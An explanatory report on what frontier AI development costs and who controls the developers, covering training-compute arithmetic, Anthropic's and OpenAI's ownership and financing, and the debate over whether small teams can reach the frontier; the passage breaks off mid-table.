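# Capital, team size and company control in frontier AI development

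## What frontier development involves and who controls the developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Leading AI companies*. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The work takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can pay for out of their own earnings. Much of the money comes from investors, lenders or a parent company, and whoever supplies it may gain some say over how the developer runs, which can include whether it holds back a model that its own staff think unsafe.

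### How a model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs text through the function in tokens, which are short words or parts of long ones, and the function predicts each next token. Software then calculates how a slight change to each parameter would have improved the predictions, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text sensibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Thousands of chips do these calculations in sync. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text, and all the groups must pool their results before the next update, so they need very fast connections and normally sit in one data centre or a few linked ones.

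Post-training turns the raw model into a product. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers, then move to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests on code, or, for something like tone, it may be a second model trained on people's stated preferences. The chips spend much of this stage generating attempts rather than updating parameters, which makes the work easier to spread over separate sites.

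The next stage is inference, or serving users. The parameters stay fixed, and the chips produce answers one token at a time. Users' requests are independent of each other, so small groups of chips in distant locations can handle different requests.

But serving models competes with development for the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after devoting a larger share to development in 2024. Within development, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its released models. Research compute includes those final runs as well as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A quoted price for "training" a model could cover only the final runs or all research compute, and much of the disagreement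 about what frontier AI costs comes from confusing the two.

### Counting compute

Researchers measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.) A simple rule gives the approximate total for pretraining. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its guess, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the software works out the correction. So:

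training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 10^26 often used as a round number for a large run. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count toward the estimate.

FLOP can be converted into chips using the speed of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this figure to convert other chips into "H100 equivalents". No training run achieves the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. If utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) were 40%, one H100 would need about 4,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need about two weeks. The time roughly doubles with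 the more precise 16-bit numbers that many runs use.

FLOP is a useful unit because it stays the same while chips get faster and rental prices change, so training runs from 2023 and 2026 can be compared. But it measures the amount of computation and is a weak guide to a model's quality, since a developer with better data or a better training method can get a stronger model from the same number of operations.

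### Three meanings of "small"

Whether a "small" developer can build a frontier model depends a lot on what "small" means. People use the word to mean that a developer has few staff, has little money, or is independent of the large technology companies. A developer can easily be small in one of these senses but not in the others.

Anthropic ended 2024 with roughly 940 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year, a figure that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, or about $2.7 million per employee. Anthropic was already bigger than a small team, which has a few hundred people at most, but it still spent as much as a very large company. The opposite case is BigScience, a volunteer project that in 2022 released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters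 anyone can download and run. More than a thousand researchers took part, using donated supercomputer time. A team of five inside Google may have access to an enormous stock of chips but no independence.

Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of labour. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents in interactive use at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The agents' hours cannot simply be added to the employees', because the study also identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Still, 300 people in late 2026 can do far more work than 300 people could in 2023.

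Independence is the hardest of the three to judge. An independent developer is neither owned by a large technology company nor mainly dependent on one. Ownership is fairly easy to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, though Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that this overlooks how much of them the technology giants have bought. He concedes that the stakes fall short of control, and speculates that this is only because control would raise red flags. Of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), $50 billion came from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI signed supply partnerships with both at the same time.

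According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It seems fairest to describe the two companies as independent in ownership but dependent on several competing suppliers for computing power.

### The leading developers in December 2026

Epoch AI tracks five developers as the frontier in computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). The compute column below gives Epoch AI's rough median estimates. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so it may not rank second behind OpenAI.

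Anthropic's staff figure comes from its registration filing, as reported by EconoTimes. OpenAI's comes from Tetley (2026), citing a Financial Times report that the company plans to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The table gives no number for the other three because a division's headcount is not comparable to a whole company's. Epoch AI explains in *AI companies* that many OpenAI employees do support work, and their counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

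The OpenAI percentages come from Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). According to *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, Microsoft's 27% dates from a restructuring in October 2025, so it predates the large funding rounds of 2026.

| Developer | Who owns it | Staff | Chips | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit (26%), and Microsoft (27%), before the 2026 rounds; also Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | About 4,500 in March 2026; plan for 8,000 by year-end | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million |
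| Google DeepMind | Google | No comparable count | Uses Google's own | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders since November 2026, along with founders, staff and business partners | About 5,300 in September 2026 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google; since 2026 also from SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | No comparable count | Draws on Meta's fleet | 1.00 million |
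| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, a public company since June 2026 | No comparable count | Uses SpaceX's own; SpaceX also rents some out | 0.62 million |

The five face competition from Chinese developers, which publish strong open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these models on its index of cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. Whether that counts as being at the frontier or just behind it depends partly on how the frontier is defined.

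### How control of a company works

A company's board of directors hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and in principle can stop a product launch. Directors do not run the company from day to day and mostly know what the executives choose to tell them, which limits their judgment when a safety decision depends on technical detail. Shareholders elect the directors, ordinarily with one vote per share. Under the usual rules, a holder with more than half the votes can fill every seat, and a holder with 10% needs allies to fill even one.

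Founders can loosen this link between money and votes by creating several classes of shares. One class might carry ten votes a share and another none, or a class might carry only the right to name certain directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an elaborate case, in which business partners mostly hold shares without votes, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, and a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which normally means that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from some of its governance rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors.

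Separate rights of this kind matter because an ordinary stake shrinks when a company sells new shares and the holder does not buy any. OpenAI's February 2026 investment added $110 billion to a company that the investors valued at $730 billion, which by itself would have cut a 27% stake to about 23.5%. The OpenAI Foundation has a special right to appoint directors, which it keeps however small its stake becomes, unless someone changes the rules.

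Changing a company's rules often takes a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters of the votes. This gives a minority a veto, since anyone with slightly more than one third of the votes can block a change that needs two thirds. If the threshold applies to all shares rather than to votes cast, shareholders who don't vote count as opponents too. A supermajority rule can protect a safety provision from impatient investors, but it can equally protect a bad arrangement. It offers little protection if a single friendly group already has enough votes to meet the threshold.

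OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. PBC directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

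This legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but does much less to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over a PBC's failure to balance competing interests. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Lenders and suppliers can also influence a developer, possibly more than voting shareholders do. Lenders write conditions into their loans, such as a minimum cash balance, and a breach can let them demand early repayment. Suppliers can have similar leverage. Your AI Reference (2026), relaying CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of a data centre in Memphis, and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns a competing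 developer. Nothing suggests that SpaceX has used this position to influence a decision at Anthropic, but Anthropic's management can hardly ignore the possibility.

One company can have several of these roles at once, as Microsoft does as a shareholder, supplier and creditor of OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that period (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Investors without votes can still decline to fund the next round, and OpenAI continues to raise money. It reportedly raised another $11 billion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

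Employees have influence because they can leave, and the few who know how to run a frontier training project are hard to replace. It is less clear whether they push for caution or speed. A researcher may threaten to resign over a rushed launch, but staff also own shares, and someone with most of their savings in the company has a financial reason to dislike a long delay. Dina (2026) reported in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of public trading.

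There are two main disputes in this debate. The first is whether small teams can reach the frontier. Sceptics point to the size of the computing bills, while optimists point to how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls and to what some lean laboratories have already built. The second is whether company structures such as trusts, nonprofit control and special shares can protect safety decisions from financial pressure, or whether funders get their way in the end. Company structure matters more if small teams can't reach the frontier. If a frontier model needs tens of billions of dollars, every independent developer needs outside capital, and the terms it accepts are very important. If a few hundred people with modest funds can build one, a developer could protect its judgement by needing less money, but many others could also build frontier models, including some with no interest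 in safety.

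## The case that the frontier requires billions of dollars

Sceptics about small developers argue that competing at the frontier takes billions of dollars, although most final training runs probably cost much less. The billions go on experiments before the run, on staff, and on the chips that serve paying customers, whose money helps to fund the next model. Sceptics add that even a well-funded newcomer would struggle, because data centres take years to build and established companies can copy a good idea in the meantime.

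### The price of a final run

The simplest way to price a training run is to work out what its chips would cost to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, do this with a formula that Epoch AI uses:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip actually performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that number gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

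Suppose training a model takes 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the 16-bit speed of both Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version made for China. At 30% utilisation, the run needs about 94 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 50,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $187 million.

Nobody outside a company knows its exact utilisation or rental price. Denain and Wu put pretraining utilisation at 15% to 35% and the rental price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which gives the range below. The last row uses the central assumptions, but with the H100's 8-bit speed.

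| Case | Peak FLOP per second | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 9.89 × 10^14 | 30% | $2.00 | 94 million | $187 million |
| Cheap | 9.89 × 10^14 | 35% | $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million |
| Expensive | 9.89 × 10^14 | 15% | $3.00 | 187 million | $562 million |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.979 × 10^15 | 30% | $2.00 | 47 million | $94 million |

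Denain and Wu chose low utilisation figures because the H800 has slower memory and slower connections than the H100. An American developer with unrestricted chips might therefore do better than the expensive case. But reinforcement learning wastes much more of a chip's capacity than pretraining does, because the chips spend so much of their time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for that stage, and as low as 1% in their appendix. If a quarter of the 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the central estimate would rise by half, to about $281 million.

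Lower precision saves money, though perhaps less than the last row suggests. For a model trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu raise the peak speed by only about 53%, which would cut the cost by a third. The saving could be larger on new chips. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips were only twice as fast.

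New chips also rent for more per hour, so the useful measure is operations per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cost-effectiveness has historically improved by about 30% a year. But in 2026 a shortage raised rental prices. Epoch AI found in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, puts short-term rental prices more than 40% above their February low. A 40% rise would take the central estimate from $187 million to about $262 million.

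Most start-ups and universities cannot afford these sums, but a well-funded private company could. The sceptics' case would be weak if these were the only costs.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, also cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. McCandlish said the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, he also said that the figure covers post-training, including reinforcement learning.

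So the worked example is roughly an upper limit for most of the year's Claude models. Even under the higher-cost assumptions, a final training run of that size costs well under a billion dollars.

The word "most" allows exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He supposes that Fable 5.0 might have used about 3 × 10^26, and he guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. At the central rates, those two runs would cost about $560 million and $2.8 billion. His guesses deserve some caution because the disclosure led him to halve his estimate of the hardware behind an earlier group of Claude models.

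It is also unclear how far the figure applies to other developers. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, a newcomer without Anthropic's methods would need more compute to build an equally good model. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, but still calls compute an important foundation of research. A sceptic would point out that developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need chips.

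The disclosure also makes an older argument about cost outdated. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if that growth continued. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model would fit that projection, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall far below it. The study remains useful for the years up to 2024, but it is a poor guide to what a typical frontier model costs now.

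### The research before the run

Before the final training run, a developer has to choose among many designs, data mixtures and training methods. It tests them on small models, then the promising ones on larger models, because some ideas stop working at scale. The cost of the final run excludes these tests and all other research compute. The widely quoted low cost of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered only the final run.

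Denain and Wu tried to measure how much the rest adds. Companies rarely publish such figures, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over a year with the cost of training the models it released in a window one quarter later, because a developer pays for much of the research months before a launch. They took the training FLOP mostly from Epoch AI's database and priced it with the formula above. Where a company had published too little for a firm number, they used a range. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, price and the missing FLOP counts. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

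The last column of the table applies each company's share to the $187 million run in the worked example. It is only an illustration.

| Developer | Research compute over one year | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs | Research compute per $187 million final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million | About $1.9 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million | About $830 million |
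| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million | About $1.5 billion |

Final training runs accounted for a small share of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. OpenAI's small share is therefore less likely to be a fluke.

The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family cuts the share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound, because they could subtract Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's spending figure includes only payments to outside suppliers of compute, so its total research spending may have been higher.

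The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. Final runs may therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending. This matters to regulators who count operations, but developers still have to pay for idle chips.

Multiplying up from a final run in this way also has problems. A company releases several models a year, and the calculation assigns each one a share of all the company's research spending, including spending on work that will only be useful later. Dividing the $562 million run by the 9.6% share to get a cost of almost $6 billion would also be a mistake. For MiniMax and Z.ai at least, the shares depend on assumptions about utilisation and price. If chips cost more than Denain and Wu assumed, the final runs would have taken a larger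 share of the companies' disclosed spending.

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications, rumours and rivals' models, and so skip many failed experiments. It would then be likely to spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

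Sceptics reply that this describes catching up, which is easier than leading. A developer that wants to be first cannot wait for another company to pay for the failed experiments. This seems right for a developer that wants to lead. But a model can also count as a frontier model if it is close to the best available when it comes out, and the $1.9 billion in the table is probably too high for a developer satisfied with that.

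### Staff, customers and long-term commitments

Research compute accounts for less than half of Anthropic's spending, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of three developers' expenses. The Anthropic figures are rough and come from press reports in late 2025. The figures for the other two companies come from their listing documents.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
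|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Serving users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including all other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

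(Epoch AI's nine-month figure for MiniMax's research compute is almost the same as Denain and Wu's twelve-month figure, so at least one of them is probably a little off.)

At both Chinese companies, staff cost much less than research compute, so a developer with very few employees would still have most of the costs. The table has no separate line for data. Generating synthetic data counts as research compute, while licences and payments to outside experts who write or grade examples presumably fall under "other".

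All three companies spent far more than they earned. Z.ai's expenses were more than eleven times its revenue, MiniMax's were about six times, and even Anthropic's were more than double.

Sales pay for a growing part of the research at the largest developers, and investors are more willing to fund a company that has customers. A laboratory that sold nothing would save the 28% that Anthropic spent on serving users, but it would need a donor or a parent company to fund everything else.

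Spending on compute has grown a great deal since 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and that its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

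Computing and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to the company filing cited by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The share had been 48% in the previous quarter. About $5 billion of the spending went on short-term commitments, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, and this compute cost Anthropic significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. The company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

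A developer can get cheaper compute by committing to it years ahead, but it has to be very sure of its future income. Nolan puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year on average. But the company warns in its filing that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that long-term contracts do not cover much of it.

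Anthropic has not published how much of the $895 billion is for research, and a large part will presumably go to serving customers. The total may also be far more than the company needs if demand is lower than expected. It therefore should not be read as the price of being at the frontier, but the commitments do show what a newcomer would face if it tried to compete for the same chips. A small developer renting by the month would probably pay the higher short-term price, while its largest rivals moved to cheaper long-term supply.

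### Borrowing the money

One objection is that a developer can borrow the money instead of having it in hand. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

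The details are less encouraging for a newcomer. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from sales of this hardware, must cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of the lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also last in line for repayment, asked for 8.5%. Google similarly backed the separate loans for the data centre buildings.

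Anthropic could borrow so much because its sales were growing fast and two rich suppliers stood to gain from its success. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, so they evidently had some faith in Anthropic itself, or at least in the resale value of the chips. A developer with no product would have a hard time borrowing, with or without a guarantee, because it would lack the customers that reassured Anthropic's lenders. It could still fund its research by selling shares to investors who believed in its founders, as some have.

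### What money cannot buy quickly

A newcomer with tens of billions of dollars would still have to wait for its computers, because construction requires a site with a large power connection, permits, equipment and builders ready to start. Anthropic spread its programme's buildings over five sites belonging to different developers, partly to use power and permits the developers already had. According to Epoch AI, the alternative was to wait for one company to acquire and develop every site.

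Nesov estimates that even a funder with a country's budget would need one to two years to turn money into working compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a data centre built to match today's record would open with less than a third of the largest site's capacity if it took one year to build, and less than a tenth if it took two, though the trend may well slow down.

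Renting chips is quicker. The worked example needs 50,000 chips for about eleven weeks, and many more than that exist outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This weakens the sceptics' case, at least for a developer that only wants to make one final training run.

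This weakness may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at that point, and their holdings were growing faster than the total. In one projection, Epoch AI starts them at 20% and assumes their compute quadruples each year while the world's supply triples. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration and warns that growth at that pace could not continue without dramatic changes in the economy.

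Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a similar result sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he argued that the two companies will outbid everyone for new chips because they earn more from each chip than anyone else can. If he is right, a newcomer will find it harder each year to compete using investors' money, because it must match prices that its rivals can pay from revenue. Smaller companies that already have customers face the same problem. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

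### Copying by established companies

In June 2023, on a visit to India, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that it was hopeless for a start-up with $10 million to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models, although he added that people should try anyway. He still seems right about the money. At the central rates, $10 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a twentieth of the compute for the run in the worked example, and leaves nothing for experiments. But his remark is now mainly of historical interest, and the harder question is whether a newcomer with much more money, or a much better idea, could succeed.

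Nesov argues that a better training method would not be enough to keep a small team at the frontier. If the team found a method that produced a much stronger model with the same compute, rivals would learn it from a publication, from departing staff or from the model's behaviour. The large developers could then use it at once in their existing data centres. Because methods that outperform others with little compute generally do even better with more, the large developers would end up with the stronger models. Investors might by then be eager to fund the small team, but it would need one to two years to get comparable computing power, and the leaders would have advanced further in that time. Before the first one-gigawatt campuses were complete, Nesov estimated that each would cost about $45 billion and that five gigawatts would cost about $200 billion.

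Nesov's example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and other developers soon adopted the approach. Nesov infers that developers can switch methods, and that those with the most compute gain the most from a new one.

The example is good evidence that ideas spread fast, but it is awkward for his argument in one respect, because the company that copied so quickly was the smaller one. Ideas that spread fast help small developers as well as large ones, though large developers can still apply them with more chips.

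The argument also depends on rivals learning the method quickly, and they may not. If McCandlish is right that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, then some methods stay inside one company long enough to be useful, even in a field where researchers often change jobs. A small team that kept its method secret for two years might have time to turn it into revenue and computing power. It would have to sell access to its model during that time, since a team that hides its results will find it hard to raise billions of dollars.

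Nesov's argument is more convincing about who stays in the lead than about who can build a frontier model at all. A newcomer has still built a frontier model even if large rivals overtake it after a year. If the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling, another newcomer may be able to do the same.

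## The case that small teams can reach the frontier

Optimists accept that the leading developers spend billions but argue that a small team could do without most of that spending. The cost of matching an existing model falls every year, extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, and ideas leak out of the large companies. Someone may also invent a kind of AI that needs hardly any compute.

Most of the evidence is about small teams catching up to the frontier rather than leading it. Matching last year's best model for a few million dollars is impressive, but a team that does so is still behind the large companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

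### The falling cost of catching up

The training compute needed to match a given model falls over time because developers find better algorithms and data. Catch-up efficiency is how much it falls in a year. To measure it, researchers pick a score on a set of tests and list the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. They then fit a line through those models to get the yearly fall.

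MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a high estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper compares compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, it plots a separate line showing how the compute needed to reach that score changed over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data showed a decline of almost 60-fold a year.

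The usual older estimate of about threefold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024). It used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, while MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists other estimates of three- to fourfold, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat higher figures than earlier work. Its appendix uses nearly the same method as MIRI and gives a median of about tenfold, but single results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

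A commenter on the MIRI post objected that its result depends on wasteful models. Grok 3, from xAI, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looks like a huge advance. The author reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and three score levels that did not depend on these models also showed falls of 16-fold or more. The commenter conceded the point but noted that one or two models should not move an average that much.

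Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, which makes them look better than they are. Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about one eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. But it wrote much longer answers, and by the author's estimate, running it through the tests cost about $38, against $3.40 for the older model.

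The estimates also leave out the compute behind any stronger model that helped produce the training data, an omission that could matter a lot. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, mainly from its author's experience, that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

The author guessed 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold. The commenter also thought threefold was too low for catching up, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one DeepSeek model over the following year. A figure in the teens therefore seems reasonable for benchmark scores, though it isn't very reliable.

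The choice of rate makes an enormous difference after two years. Suppose a leader has just spent $187 million on a final training run, the central estimate for 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computing stays the same, the cost of matching the result later is $187 million divided by the yearly fall raised to the number of years:

| Yearly fall in compute | After six months | After one year | After two years |
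|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $108 million | $62 million | $21 million |
| 16-fold | $47 million | $12 million | $730,000 |
| 60-fold | $24 million | $3 million | $52,000 |

A well-funded start-up could afford anything in the last column, though experiments would add to the cost. If the final run took 12.3% of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for Z.ai, the two-year totals would be about $170 million at threefold and $6 million at 16-fold.

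But a model that matches the best of two years ago is not a frontier model. A developer that wants to be only six months behind must still pay $47 million to $108 million at the two lower rates, not counting experiments, and one that wants to lead gets no discount. The rates are also least certain for the strongest models. At scores of 50 and above, MIRI's main analysis had at most two record-setting models per level, released within two months of each other, and its author gave those levels no weight.

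### Diminishing returns to compute

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) go further and argue that even a developer that never raises its budget will eventually come close to the leaders.

They start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs, which relates a model's loss to its training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a lower number is better:

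loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Only the first term shrinks as compute grows, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

Now take two developers that each begin with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Chips get 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. So the developer that keeps spending $1,000 still gets 3.9 times as much effective compute every year. The other developer raises its budget 3.57-fold a year as well, which multiplies its effective compute by 14. After t years, the gap between their losses is:

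gap ≈ 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

Both developers start 0.85 above the floor. The first power describes the developer with the fixed budget, and the second describes the one with the growing budget. Both powers shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually closes, but it widens at first because the second shrinks faster.

| Years | Growing budget | Loss with fixed budget | Loss with growing budget | Gap |
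|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
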